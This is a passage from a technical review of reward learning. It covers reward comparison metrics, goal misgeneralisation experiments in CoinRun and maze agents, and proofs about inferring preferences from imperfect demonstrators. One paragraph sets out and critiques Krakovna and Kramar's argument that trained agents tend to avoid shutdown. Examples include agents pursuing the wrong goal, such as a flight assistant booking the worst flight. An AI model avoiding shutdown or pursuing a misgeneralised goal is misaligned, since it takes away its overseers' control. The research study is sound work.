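| B to B | 0 | 2 | 0 | −0.25 | −0.5 | −0.5 |

Before standardisation, X has a correlation of −0.71 with the true reward and Y has a correlation of 0, so X looks worse. After standardisation, X has a correlation of 1 and a distance of 0. Y still has a correlation of 0, which gives a distance of 0.71.

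EPIC doesn't use the environment's transition probabilities, so it treats two rewards as different even if they differ only by S'-redistribution, which doesn't affect behaviour in that environment. Skalse and colleagues addressed this in 2023 with a family of distances called STARC (Standardised Reward Comparison). One version works as follows:

1. Choose a fixed policy and calculate its value function $V$ under each reward in a particular environment. Replace each reward with $\mathbb{E}[R(s,a,s')-V(s)+\gamma V(s')]$, averaged over the possible next states.
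2. Divide the result by its length, to remove the scale. (If it is zero everywhere, leave it at zero.)
3. Measure the ordinary distance between the two results.

Skalse and colleagues proved that distances in this family give upper and lower bounds on the worst-case regret in that environment. In the example, with a policy that chooses at random, X is again at distance 0 from the true reward, and Y is at distance 1.41 out of a maximum of 2.

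The STARC distance depends on the environment in which it is calculated. Suppose the learner stored X by action, so that in A "stay" earns 2 and "go" earns 0. If the door then jams on A's side, both actions leave the agent in A and earn the same true reward, but X still assigns a higher reward to "stay". The STARC distance rises from 0 to 1.17. Calculating the distance only in the training environment would not have revealed this error, so the experimenter should calculate it in the environments where the reward will be applied.

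Random variation between training runs also produces different rewards. An experimenter would therefore need several runs in each order to check whether rewards from opposite orders differ more than rewards from the same order with different random seeds.

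## Experiments that train agents on one goal after another

Reinforcement-learning researchers have come closer to testing whether the order of training changes what an agent values. They train an agent on a reward they know, then infer from its later choices which goal it has acquired. As in inverse reinforcement learning, several goals can fit everything the agent did in training.

### Goals that fit the training

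Goal misgeneralisation occurs when an agent keeps its skills in a new environment but uses them to pursue the wrong goal. Langosco, Koch and colleagues demonstrated it in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022) with CoinRun, a video game in which an agent dodges enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers moved it to random places, the agent still dodged the obstacles but generally ignored the coin and ran to the end. Reaching the end had always meant getting the coin in training, so the reward was consistent with either goal. Langosco and colleagues compare this to Amin and Singh's experimental unidentifiability.

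*Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents* (Krakovna and Kramar, 2023) defines the *training-compatible goal set*. This set contains every reward function over states for which the trained agent's action is optimal in each state it visited during training. It is the same as the feasible reward set for an optimal agent, except that only visited states impose constraints. In CoinRun, the set includes rewards for reaching the coin and rewards for reaching the end of the level.

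They use the set to argue that trained agents will tend to avoid being shut down in new situations. Take a goal for which shutting down is best, and swap the reward of the shutdown state with that of a state the agent could keep returning to. If the agent is patient enough, avoiding shutdown is now best. If there are $n$ such states, at least $n$ compatible goals favour avoiding shutdown for every one that favours accepting it. The argument treats rewards in unvisited states as free, which strictly requires those states to have been out of reach in training. (Otherwise, a large reward behind a door the agent never opened would have made opening it the better choice.)

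Krakovna and Kramar turn this count into a probability by assuming that training picks a goal from the set at random. CoinRun is evidence against that assumption, because agents trained with different random seeds consistently ran to the end of the level. The training algorithm and the network evidently make some compatible goals more likely than others.

*Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) gives a small example of both problems. An assistant learns to book flights from a customer's past choices. The customer dislikes stops, night flights and high prices, with weights of −5, −3 and −1. Two past choices fit these weights, but they also fit −5, 2 and 1, which describe someone who likes expensive night flights. The assistant happens to learn the second set and later books the worst flight on offer.

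### What more varied training changed

Varying the training environments can rule out the wrong goal. In CoinRun, placing the coin at random in just 2% of training levels greatly reduced the failure, and more randomness reduced it further. Shah and colleagues repeated the experiment and found that spreading coins over the last 20% of the level was enough for agents to find coins anywhere. Agents needed more variation in a maze with cheese in the top right corner. Langosco and colleagues found that these agents still used the corner as a guide until the cheese had appeared over quite a large region.

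Variation can also come from longer training episodes. In another experiment by Shah and colleagues, an agent on a grid earns 1 for each apple it collects and loses 1 each time a monster catches it. It can pick up shields, each of which destroys one monster. Agents trained on 25-step episodes almost always had monsters around them, so collecting shields was useful. In 200-step tests, they often destroyed all the monsters and then kept collecting shields, which left less time for apples. Agents trained on 100-step episodes had also practiced with no monsters left, and they behaved almost exactly like agents trained on 200-step episodes.

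The short episodes contained evidence about the intended goal, since the agent earned rewards for apples and never for shields. But an agent that always preferred shields would still have done well in training, so training did little to correct that preference. A learner can therefore acquire the wrong goal even when its reward data are enough to rule that goal out.

Another remedy is to keep several candidate goals and ask a person to choose between them. In *CoinRun*, Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) let an agent explore 50 levels with randomly placed coins but gave it no rewards there. Their algorithm produced two candidate rewards, one for the coin and one for the right-hand end, and a person could pick the correct one by comparing two pictures. After further training on the chosen reward, the agent got the coin in 72% of new levels, compared with 65% for an agent that pursued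 the average of the two candidates, 59% for an ordinary agent and 56% for a simple policy of always moving right. The algorithm is proprietary, so other researchers can't easily check or extend this result.

These experiments changed which environments the agent trained in, or what it learned about them. They didn't reverse the order of a fixed set.

### Training on two objects in sequence

*Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (Brown and Young, 2026) did reverse the order. Its agents move through randomly generated 8-by-8 mazes and see each maze as an image. In each stage of training, one kind of object, such as a red cross, is the goal. Reaching it gives a reward of 1 and ends the episode, and every other step gives a reward of −0.1.

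The goals come in three colours (red, blue and black) and four shapes (cross, plus, diamond and ring). Brown and Young first trained 12 agents, one for each combination, for 3 million steps. They then made eight copies of each agent and trained one copy on each of the eight red or black objects for another 3 million steps. They left out blue second goals because red and blue are equivalent in the image. This gave 96 agents trained in two stages and 108 agents in all.

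To find out what the agents had come to value, Brown and Young put two objects in a maze and recorded which one the agent reached first, if it reached either within 200 steps. They used 24 objects, some of which had a new colour or one of two new shapes. Each agent completed 100 episodes for each of the 276 possible pairs.

### From choices to preference scores

Brown and Young summarise each agent's choices with Elo scores, the system used to rank chess players. Each object gets one score $V$, and the predicted probability that the agent chooses A over B is

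$$\frac{1}{1+10^{-(V_A-V_B)/400}}.$$

A lead of 191 points means that the agent chooses A three times as often as B. The method includes episodes in which the agent reaches neither object by treating "neither" as a third competitor with a score of 0. Suppose an agent reaches A in 60 episodes, B in 20 and neither in 20. In pairwise comparisons, A beats both B and "neither" by 3 to 1, and B ties with "neither". Scores of 191 for A and 0 for B fit all three comparisons.

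Apart from the units, this is the soft-optimal model for a single choice, so the researchers are inferring a simple reward from behaviour. The inference could fail, because an agent might prefer crosses to rings, rings to diamonds and diamonds to crosses, and no set of scores would describe those preferences well.

To check for this, Brown and Young fitted each agent's scores to three quarters of its pairs and used them to predict the rest. In 89.73% of held-out pairs, the scores correctly predicted which object the agent would choose more often, compared with 50% for guessing. This figure is an average over 298 agents, including 190 from an extended experiment, and excludes near-ties. One number per object therefore captures most of the agents' preferences, even though they never had to choose between two goals during training. This result doesn't show that the network contains an explicit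 goal. A low score for crosses could mean that the agent detects them but assigns them little value, or that it barely detects the shape.

### Early goals persist and can block later ones

After one stage of training, shape usually influenced choices more than colour did. An agent trained on a red cross strongly preferred crosses of any colour to red objects of any shape. But an agent trained on a red diamond strongly preferred red objects and cared only weakly about diamonds. In a similar, earlier test by Langosco and colleagues, an agent trained to reach a yellow line chose a yellow gem over a red line 89% of the time. Which feature has more influence seems to depend on the particular shapes and colours.

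The first goal still affected agents' preferences after the second stage. One agent, trained on a blue diamond and then on a cross of another colour, still strongly preferred blue objects and diamonds while also learning to value crosses. Brown and Young checked this across all the two-stage agents by comparing each with agents whose training differed only in the feature of interest. Features that appeared only in the first goal scored much higher than they did in agents that had never trained on them.

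When the two goals shared a feature, the first stage also interfered with the second. An agent that already pursued one red shape and then trained on a red cross came to value red even more, but it valued crosses much less than an agent trained only on the red cross did. Psychologists call a similar effect *blocking*. An animal that has learned that a light predicts food learns little about a tone later presented with the light, because the light already predicts the food. Similarly, an agent that already heads for red objects will often reach the red cross without learning anything about its shape. Some agents performed no worse when the goal changed, which supports this explanation.

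Because of blocking, reversing the two stages can change the final preferences. A shape often ended up with a much higher value when it appeared in the first goal than when it appeared in the second, but only if the two goals shared a feature. Brown and Young found no strong effect of order when the goals had no feature in common.

These comparisons are less extensive than the number of agents suggests. Only the eight red and black objects served as both first and second goals. They form 16 pairs that share a colour or shape and 12 that don't. Brown and Young also trained each agent with a single random seed, so a difference between two individual agents could be due to chance, although the averages over many pairs are fairly persuasive. The effects appear in bar charts without numerical values, so the researchers' fitted model gives a clearer idea of their size.

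### Latent policy gradients

The model, called *latent policy gradients*, predicts an agent's preferences from its training history alone. It replaces the network's 4.8 million parameters with ten numbers and simulates how training would change those numbers.

1. An object's value is the sum of the values of its colour and shape. If $\phi$ is a list with a 1 for each feature the object has and a 0 for the others, its value is $v=\phi\cdot Sw$. The ten numbers in $w$ change during training. The matrix $S$ stays fixed and controls how quickly the agent learns about each feature and how far learning about one feature affects another.

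2. The probability that the agent reaches the goal, rather than nothing, is $p=e^v/(1+e^v)$.

3. Each stage of training changes $w$ in small steps that increase $p+\tau h(p)$, where $h(p)$ is the entropy of the outcome. The weight $\tau$ stops the agent from becoming perfectly reliable.

4. The second stage starts from the $w$ that the first stage produced.

To make predictions, Brown and Young need the 55 adjustable entries of $S$, the weight $\tau$ and one starting value for all of $w$. They fit these 57 numbers to the choices of many agents at once and use the same values for every agent.

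The effect of a stage follows from calculus. The derivative of $p+\tau h(p)$ with respect to $p$ is

$$1+\tau\log\frac{1-p}{p}=1-\tau v,$$

so learning stops when $v=1/\tau$. The fitted $\tau$ is 0.698, which puts the goal's final value at 1.43 and the agent's success rate at 81%. If the goal is the only object in the maze, every step moves $w$ in the direction $S^T\phi$. A full stage of training therefore has the effect

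$$w_{\text{new}}=w+\frac{1/\tau-\phi\cdot Sw}{\|S^T\phi\|^2}\,S^T\phi.$$

This is the nearest point at which the goal has the required value. Each stage projects the old weights onto a new constraint, as the nearest-point learner did in the earlier worked examples.

The table shows the model's predictions for two goals that share a colour, a red cross and a red diamond, calculated by putting the fitted numbers into the formula.

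| Training | Value of red | Value of cross | Value of diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | −1.11 | −0.27 | −0.65 |
| Red cross only | −0.19 | 1.63 | −0.75 |
| Red diamond only | 0.67 | −0.71 | 0.76 |
| Red cross, then red diamond | 1.13 | 1.30 | 0.30 |
| Red diamond, then red cross | 1.15 | 0.28 | 0.71 |

Training on the red cross alone gives crosses a value of 1.63. If the agent has already trained on the red diamond, training on the red cross brings the value of crosses to only 0.28, because red already supplies much of the value that the goal needs. The model also predicts that the agent prefers the goal it trained on first to the more recent one. Offered a red cross and a red diamond, the agent chooses the cross 73% of the time if it trained on the cross first, and 39% of the time if it trained on the diamond first (leaving out episodes in which it reaches neither).

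The model also explains why order matters much less without a shared feature. The directions $S^T\phi$ are about 70 degrees apart for the red cross and the red diamond, but about 92 degrees apart for a red cross and a black diamond. Order doesn't matter when the directions are at right angles, as with the soft-optimal driver's two equations.

### How well the model predicts

Brown and Young tested the model on all 298 agents. The 190 additional agents had trained with a *distractor*, a second object that earned no reward, in at least some of their mazes. The table gives the average gap between predicted and observed choice probabilities, measured by Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is 0 for a perfect prediction. For the first column, the researchers held out a quarter of the training histories at a time. For the other two, they fitted the model to simpler histories and tested it on more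 complicated ones.

| Version of the model | Held-out histories | One stage to two stages | No distractors to distractors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full model | 0.153 | 0.185 | 0.154 |
| Ignores the order of stages | 0.155 | 0.202 | 0.158 |
| No effects between features | 0.179 | 0.207 | 0.176 |
| Uses only the last stage | 0.207 | 0.264 | 0.190 |
| Equal probability for every outcome | 0.368 | 0.378 | 0.366 |

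The full model had the smallest error in every test. It also correctly predicted which of two objects the agent would choose in 88% of all cases, and in 79% of the episodes in which the agent reached one of them. The result in the middle column is the most impressive because the model had seen only agents with one goal but still predicted the preferences of agents with two.

The comparison between versions also helps separate the effect of an agent's training goals from the effect of their order. On held-out histories, taking the first stage into account reduced the error from 0.207 to 0.153. A model given both goals but not their order achieved 96% of that improvement, and the remaining difference is smaller than the standard error of either estimate. When the researchers fitted the models to one-stage agents and tested them on two-stage agents, order accounted for a larger share of the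 improvement, about 21%.

These averages understate how much order matters in the cases where it can matter. Of the 96 two-stage agents in the core experiment, 48 trained on goals with no common feature, eight trained on the same goal twice, and only 40 trained on goals that shared exactly one feature. Brown and Young acknowledge that their model may not fully capture the effects of order. Still, the results suggest that anyone predicting an agent's preferences should find out what it trained on before finding out the order.

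### Implications for inverse reinforcement learning

The maze agents learned from rewards, not demonstrations, but blocking could plausibly occur with either. Many reward-learning algorithms adjust their estimate of the reward only to the extent that it fails to explain the demonstrations. If an algorithm already estimates that a driver likes scenery, it may attribute her choice of a quiet, scenic road mostly to the scenery and learn little about her taste for quiet. The difference is that later demonstrations could correct this error if they include roads that are quiet but not scenic.

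It is also unclear how much of the effect comes from order and how much from forgetting. The agents couldn't practise their old goal during the second stage, so their final preferences depend both on what that stage taught them and on how much they retained from the first. A reward learner that keeps all its demonstrations doesn't have this problem.

The experiment is in one respect closer to reward learning than it first appears, because a single reward, 1 for reaching either object, fits both stages even though the goal changed between them. Under this reward, each stage is an environment that contains only one of the two rewarded objects. In the core experiment, the first object never appeared during the second stage, so nothing taught the agents to stop pursuing it. On this reading, an agent that still pursues its first goal has correctly retained that the first object is rewarded. But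 this reward values both objects equally, so it doesn't support a strong preference for one that comes from the order of training.

The agents were also small convolutional networks that started from random weights, used one training algorithm and learned at most two goals. Brown and Young hope to understand how the stages of training shape the values of large AI systems, such as language models that learn from text first and from rewards later. Their maze experiments are a first step and did not test a language model. A pretrained model already represents far more features than ten colours and shapes, and its goals may not split neatly into separate features in the way the latent model assumes they do.

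To help separate the effect of order from forgetting, researchers could take agents that had learned the same two goals in opposite orders and train both groups further on a mixture of both goals. Under the projection model, the difference between the groups should disappear, as it does when the nearest-point learner repeats its equations. If the difference remained, the first goal would have had a lasting influence that the model doesn't include.

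## Proofs about demonstrators who make mistakes

The identification theorems assume that the observer knows how the demonstrator turns a reward into behaviour, but nobody knows this exactly for people. If a woman buys a product after seeing a manipulative advertisement, she may want the product, or the advertisement may have manipulated her into buying it. An observer who doesn't know how rational she is has to infer both her reward and her way of making decisions from the same actions.

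### Planners and rewards

In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) define a *planner* $p$ as a rule that turns a reward $R$ into a policy $p(R)$. A person's planner therefore contains all of their skills, biases and blind spots. An observer who knows the policy $\pi$ has to find a pair $(p,R)$ with $p(R)=\pi$.

Their first theorem is that every reward is compatible with every policy. The one-line proof is that, for any policy, there is a planner that returns that policy whatever the reward is, so any reward combined with this planner produces the policy.

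Suppose the driver takes the coast road every day, on ordinary mornings and on holidays. Three different explanations fit this behaviour equally well. She may be a perfect maximiser with weights $(1,0)$, who loves scenery and always gets it. She may be a perfect minimiser with weights $(-1,0)$, who hates scenery and always picks the road she likes least. Or she may have no preferences and take the coast road out of habit.

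The minimiser is an example of a general construction. For any planner $p$, define $-p$ as the planner that treats each reward as its opposite, so that $(-p)(R)=p(-R)$. Then

$$(-p)(-R)=p(R),$$

and the pair $(-p,-R)$ fits whatever $(p,R)$ fits. This holds for biased planners as well as perfect ones. Armstrong and Mindermann also describe a greedy planner, which looks only at immediate reward, paired with $R_\pi$, the reward for copying the demonstrator that Cao and colleagues also describe.

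A system that knows nothing about the reward can't protect itself by acting cautiously. Armstrong and Mindermann apply a theorem by Everitt and colleagues that for any policy the system adopts, some reward gives that policy at least half of the largest regret any policy could have. Suppose the system must choose one of two roads whose rewards lie between −1 and 1. If it always takes the same road, its regret could be 2. If it tosses a coin, its regret could still be 1, and no policy can guarantee less.

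### The argument from simplicity

A driver who hates scenery and unfailingly seeks it out sounds contrived, and scientists usually prefer simpler explanations. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces an object. They then argue that simplicity doesn't pick out the right pair:

1. A program for a planner and a reward becomes a program for the policy with one short addition, an instruction to apply the planner to the reward. No pair that fits can therefore be much shorter than the shortest program for the policy.
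2. A program for the policy becomes a program for the driver with no preferences by adding a zero reward and a planner that ignores its input. The greedy pair needs only slightly more. These degenerate pairs are therefore close to the shortest possible.
3. Reversing the signs of a planner and a reward takes only a few symbols, so the right pair and its opposite have nearly the same length.
4. The right pair is considerably longer than the degenerate ones.

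The first three steps are proofs, provided the programming language can express these operations briefly. This condition is a real limitation, because one could design a language in which the right pair has the shortest program, and there is no agreed definition of a reasonable language. Small differences in length also have large effects: a standard simplicity prior halves the probability for each extra bit, so a difference of 20 bits gives odds of about a million to one. Which pair gets this advantage depends on the language, and we can't infer from the person's behaviour which language to use.

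The fourth step is a conjecture. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that a realistic planner must specify how strong each bias is in each situation, for example why an irrelevant number sways what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. People also disagree about which choices are rational, so picking one account of someone's biases requires information that their behaviour doesn't contain.

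Simplicity fails to single out the right pair of planner and reward whether or not the conjecture is true. If people really do pursue goals, the shortest program for their behaviour might contain their actual planner and reward, and the right pair would then be about as short as the degenerate ones. But it could not be much shorter than them, by the first step, and its opposite would be about as short too, by the third.

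Other definitions of simplicity have similar problems. Counting a program's running time doesn't help, because the driver with no preferences takes no longer to simulate than the policy itself. Requiring the planner and the reward to be equally complex would exclude the three standard degenerate pairs, but one could get around this requirement by using one pair in some states and another in the rest.

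### Whether more environments help

When the observer knows the behavioural model, demonstrations in a second environment can determine the reward. Armstrong and Mindermann's result, however, holds for any number of environments. If the description of each state includes which environment the person is in, a single policy covers all of them and the proofs apply unchanged.

An observer might instead require the reward to stay the same from one environment to the next. This excludes some greedy pairs. A greedy agent ignores consequences, so with a fixed reward for each state and action it would press "go" in state A equally often whether the door worked or not. An agent that presses "go" only when the door works therefore can't be greedy. But the agent with no preferences and the minimiser both still fit, because their rewards, zero and $-R$, are the same in every environment.

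More environments do help if the observer knows part of the planner. Suppose the observer knows that the driver takes each road with probability proportional to $\exp(\beta\times\text{reward})$, but doesn't know $\beta$. The driver takes the coast road on 73% of ordinary mornings and 73% of holidays. These frequencies fit both $\beta=1$ with weights $(1,0)$ and $\beta=-1$ with weights $(-1,0)$. If the observer also assumes that $\beta$ is positive, meaning that the driver tends to choose what she prefers, the two kinds of morning determine the weights up to scale.

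That conclusion requires $\beta$ to be the same on both kinds of morning. If she may be more careless on holidays, the equations become $\beta_1(w_s-w_t)=1$ and $\beta_2(w_s+w_t)=1$, and each further kind of morning adds one equation and one unknown. The observer then learns only which road she prefers in each case. Choosing informative environments helps to the extent that the person is equally careless in all of them.

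### Assumptions, calibration and other evidence

Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that the observer needs *normative assumptions*, meaning assumptions about the planner or the reward that the observer can't infer from behaviour. They point out that people constantly judge one another's wishes and mistakes, and often agree. Since the theorem applies to people too, people must already share some normative assumptions.

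One option is to build a known bias into the planner. Evans and colleagues did this for people who discount the future hyperbolically, and who therefore plan to resist a temptation but give in when it is close. Errors in such a model carry over to the inferred reward. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* uses simulations with models from behavioural psychology to show that a wrong model can cause large errors and a more accurate one reduces them.

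A demonstrator's bias can even help an observer who understands it. In an example from *Human irrationality* (2021), two rewards lie near a hole. A rational person stays away from the hole whichever reward is larger, so her choice doesn't reveal which she prefers. An over-optimistic person takes the risk and heads for the larger one. An observer who knew about her optimism would learn more from her than from the rational person.

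Another option is to learn the demonstrator's biases from tasks where the reward is known, then use them to interpret behaviour where it isn't. In *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019) tested learning the planner and the reward in separate steps and concluded that this approach faces significant practical difficulties.

In principle, calibration could correct the observer's earlier mistake about the driver who is distracted on holidays, which was to infer that $w_s+w_t$ was 0.5 instead of 1. Suppose she plays a game in which one button gives 1 point more than the other, and she presses the better button 62% of the time. If she cares only about points, her entropy weight is 2, and using that weight for her holiday trips gives the right sum. But if she was tired during the game and drives with an entropy weight of 1, the correct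 sum is 0.5. Calibration therefore requires the experimenter to know what the person wanted in the game, and to be right that she makes the same mistakes outside it.

A third option is to ask the demonstrator what she wants. Her statements narrow the feasible set if we treat them as true, but answering a question is also behaviour. A minimiser could consistently say the opposite of what she wants, just as she consistently chooses it. The observer therefore has to assume that people's statements tend to reflect their preferences, which is plausible but far from exact. Armstrong and Mindermann note that people's reports of their own values can change with the order of the questions.

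The demonstrator's decision process can provide further evidence. In Armstrong and Mindermann's example, Alice is playing poker against Bob and calls. She may want his money and have worked out from the cards that she will probably win, or she may want to flatter him by letting him win and have judged from his confidence that she will probably lose. She calls either way, but the two calculations use different information, so a record of her reasoning could reveal her goal. This works only if the observer can tell what each part of the calculation represents, which for a human means interpreting brain activity.

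### Which modelling errors are tolerable

No model of human behaviour will be exact, so it matters which errors are harmless. Skalse and Abate identify these errors for the case where the learner knows the demonstrator's complete policy. Assuming the wrong behavioural model is harmless if every reward the learner could infer has the same optimal policies as the true reward in that environment. A stricter standard requires the inferred reward to rank *all* policies correctly.

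The assumption that the demonstrator is perfectly optimal allows for no errors by either standard. For example, if the driver takes the highway by mistake one morning in a hundred, a learner that treats every action she takes as optimal infers that she likes both roads equally.

The exponential model used by Ramachandran and Amir, known as *Boltzmann rationality*, is much more robust to wrong assumptions about the demonstrator. Inference with this model recovers the right optimal policies exactly when the real demonstrator gives every action some probability and gives optimal actions the highest, so the mistakes don't have to follow the assumed formula.

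Under the stricter standard, which requires the learner to rank all policies correctly, the learner can be wrong about much less. Suppose three roads have rewards of 3, 2 and 0, and a driver takes them 50%, 20% and 30% of the time. The learner correctly infers that the first road is best, but wrongly infers that she prefers the third to the second. If the first road closes, the learner takes the third, with a regret of 2. A learner that assumes the demonstrator is Boltzmann-rational meets the stricter standard only if that assumption is true, though it may be wrong about how random the demonstrator's choices are.

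Soft optimality also tolerates only one kind of error by the stricter standard, a wrong entropy weight. The two models aren't interchangeable either, because a soft-optimal agent may choose a suboptimal action most of the time. Suppose an agent can take an exit with reward 1, or go to a junction with reward 0, where ten roads, also with reward 0, lead to the end. With $\gamma=0.9$, the entropy bonus makes the junction worth $0.9\log 10\approx2.07$ to a soft-optimal agent, which goes there about 75% of the time. A learner that assumes Boltzmann rationality would conclude that the junction is better than the exit.

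None of the standard models tolerates a wrong discount factor or wrong transition probabilities, except in environments where the actions make no difference. We can see why from the formula for a soft-optimal demonstrator. If the true discount factor is $\gamma_1$ and the learner assumes $\gamma_2$, the learner's reward is

$$\log\pi+v-\gamma_2\,\mathbb{E}[v(s')]=\big(\log\pi+v-\gamma_1\,\mathbb{E}[v(s')]\big)+(\gamma_1-\gamma_2)\,\mathbb{E}[v(s')].$$

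The part in large brackets differs from the true reward only by potential shaping, so it ranks policies correctly. The last term is a false bonus for reaching states where $v$ is high. Suppose the true discount factor is 0.95, the learner assumes 0.94, and its algorithm settles on a $v$ that is 100 higher in A than in B. The false bonus for reaching A is then 1 per step relative to B, even though the demonstrator may have been indifferent between the two states. A small error in the transition probabilities also creates a false bonus, because the learner then averages $v$ over the wrong next states.

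Limits on the size of rewards also limit $v$, and therefore the damage. Skalse and Abate's theorem requires exactly the same optimal policies, but they expect a nearly correct discount factor to give similar policies. In *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, Skalse and Abate (2024) measured the distance between rewards and reached the more pessimistic conclusion that very mild errors in the behavioural model can lead to very large errors in the reward. This is worrying in practice because researchers often choose the discount factor somewhat arbitrarily.

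The learner can also be wrong about which options a person had. A driver who takes the coast road because the highway is closed hasn't shown a preference for scenery, but a learner that doesn't know about the closure may infer one. Freedman and colleagues showed that such mistakes can be catastrophic.

### Learning from several imperfect demonstrators

One way to avoid modelling mistakes in detail is to state only how costly they are. Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, assume that each demonstrator $k$ comes with a declared limit $\varepsilon_k$ on how far their return falls short of the best possible. If $d_k$ lists how often the demonstrator takes each action in each state, with later visits discounted, a reward $r$ fits when

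$$\max_d\, r\cdot d-r\cdot d_k\le\varepsilon_k,$$

where $d$ ranges over the visit frequencies that any policy could produce. The feasible set contains the rewards that pass this test for every demonstrator. A linear program can search it.

Suppose a route has three junctions, and turning left is really better by 1/3 at each. Three demonstrators each turn left at two junctions and wrongly turn right at a different one, so each loses 1/3. To give the limits a meaning, we fix the scale of the reward so that the sizes of the three differences between left and right add up to 1. The surviving rewards then depend on the limit declared for the demonstrators:

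| Declared limit | Rewards that fit |
|---|---|
| Below 1/3 | None |
| 1/3 | Only the true reward |
| Between 1/3 and 1/2 | Several, but left is at least as good at every junction |
| Between 1/2 and 2/3 | Some that recommend right at one junction |
| 2/3 | Also the exact opposite of the true reward |

If each demonstrator can lose at most 1/3, three flawed demonstrators reveal the correct route even though none of them follows it, because they make their mistakes in different places. A reward that undervalues turning left at one junction must overvalue it at another, and under that reward the demonstrator who turned right at the second junction would have lost more than 1/3.

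Kim and colleagues prove two general versions of this. In the first, if some average of the demonstrators' visit frequencies is close to the optimal policy's, and their declared limits are small, every reward that fits makes the truly optimal policy nearly optimal. In the second, the same conclusion can hold when no demonstrator is close to optimal, provided that for each seriously wrong reward, some demonstrator is already near the declared limit and would exceed it if that reward were true.

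Adding a demonstrator never enlarges the feasible set. It always shrinks the set if the new demonstrator spends a share $\alpha$ of their time on state-action pairs that nobody had visited before and has a limit below $\alpha$ divided by the number of pairs already visited. With 100 visited pairs and $\alpha=0.2$, the limit would have to be below 0.002. This condition is sufficient but not necessary. It is so strict partly because Kim and colleagues require all rewards to be non-negative and add up to 1, which makes the average reward very small.

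The limits can't be inferred from the demonstrators' behaviour. Kim and colleagues suggest that when the limits are unknown, one can start with generous values and tighten them while checking performance on validation data. In the example, tightening until almost no reward fits would end at 1/3 and give the right answer. But suppose turning right had been correct at every junction. The same demonstrators would then each have made two mistakes and lost 2/3. Tightening would still end at 1/3 and recommend left everywhere, the worst possible route. Telling the two cases apart requires outside knowledge that the demonstrators are right more often than wrong, so a declared limit is a normative assumption in Armstrong and Mindermann's sense.

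Kim and colleagues tested their method on a 20-by-20 grid with 20 portals. Each demonstrator knew how to use only one portal and ignored the rest. As the number of demonstrators rose from 1 to 20, the shortfall of the truly optimal policy under the learned reward fell from 0.389 to 0.043. With a maximum entropy method, the shortfall barely changed, from 0.564 to 0.550, because that method assigns high reward to whatever demonstrators do often, including their common mistakes.

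They also trained a small language model to score answers to arithmetic problems, using up to five simulated demonstrators who could each use one of five tools correctly. The model scored a fully correct answer above a nearly correct one in 64% of cases with one demonstrator and 75% with five. The maximum entropy method did so in 32% of cases on average, which is worse than guessing. The researchers designed the demonstrators in both experiments, and in the grid experiment they declared a limit of 0.1 for each.

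Even with correct limits, several rewards may fit, and a constant reward always fits because of how Kim and colleagues fix the scale. They therefore choose the reward under which the demonstrators outperform a poor baseline policy by the widest margin, which adds the assumption that the baseline really is poor.

### Acting without settling the ambiguity

A system may have to act while several rewards still fit the demonstrations. It can then choose the policy with the smallest worst-case regret, or the policy that does best on average over the feasible set.

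Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, propose the worst-case rule. For a feasible set $\mathcal{R}$, the system solves

$$\min_\pi\max_{r\in\mathcal{R}}\big(V_r^*-V_r^\pi\big),$$

where $V_r^*$ is the best possible return under $r$ and $V_r^\pi$ is the return of policy $\pi$. The solution comes with a guarantee, because the minimised value is the most the system can lose if the true reward is in the set. If that value is too high, the system should gather more evidence before acting.

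In a companion paper, *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids*, Lazzati and Metelli (2025) argue that the worst-case rule can be too cautious and hard to compute. They prefer to use the average reward of the set, so the system only has to plan once, as in Kleine Buening and colleagues' method.

The two rules can disagree. Suppose the soft-optimal driver takes the coast road on 73% of ordinary mornings, so that $w_s-w_t=1$, and we know that both weights lie between −1 and 1. The feasible set is the line from $(0,-1)$ to $(1,0)$, and its average is $(0.5,-0.5)$. A system must now choose a road for her on a day when the coast road is partly jammed and a valley road is also open:

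| Road | Scenery | Traffic | Reward at (1, 0) | Reward at (0, −1) | Average reward | Worst regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coast | 1 | 0.6 | 1 | −0.6 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| Valley | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.5 | −0.2 | 0.15 | 0.5 |
| Highway | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The average rule picks the coast road. The worst-case rule picks the valley road, which is a reasonable compromise whether she loves scenery or hates traffic. (If it may choose at random, it takes the coast road one time in three and the valley road otherwise, which lowers the worst regret to 0.33.)

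The average depends on where we draw the boundaries. If the traffic weight could be as low as −2, the feasible line would run from $(-1,-2)$ to $(1,0)$ and its average would be $(0,-1)$, so the average rule would choose the highway. If the worst-case rule had to pick a single road, it would still choose the valley road, but its worst regret would rise to 0.9.

Lazzati and Metelli try to make the boundaries less arbitrary. They show that treating all rewards between −1 and 1 as equally likely can make some policies more probable than others before anyone has observed the demonstrator. They therefore reshape the set so that every policy is equally probable. If each state and action may have its own reward, the average for an optimal demonstrator is then 1 for each action they took and 0 for the alternatives in the states they visited, and the average for a soft-optimal demonstrator is $\log\pi(a|s)$.

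The average for an optimal demonstrator is thus Armstrong and Mindermann's degenerate reward $R_\pi$, at least in the visited states. Averaging removes everything the demonstrations don't determine, so only a preference for repeating the demonstrated actions remains. In one simulation, Lazzati and Metelli moved their learner to a grid where each arrow action had the opposite effect, and it still tried to repeat the demonstrator's actions. Repeating those actions is a sensible default when nothing else is known, but it loses much of the advantage a reward was supposed to have over a copied policy.

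Both rules also require the behavioural model to be specified in advance. If any planner were possible, every reward would be feasible, and so would its negative. The average reward would then be zero, and in a choice between two roads, the worst-case rule would select each road with equal probability.

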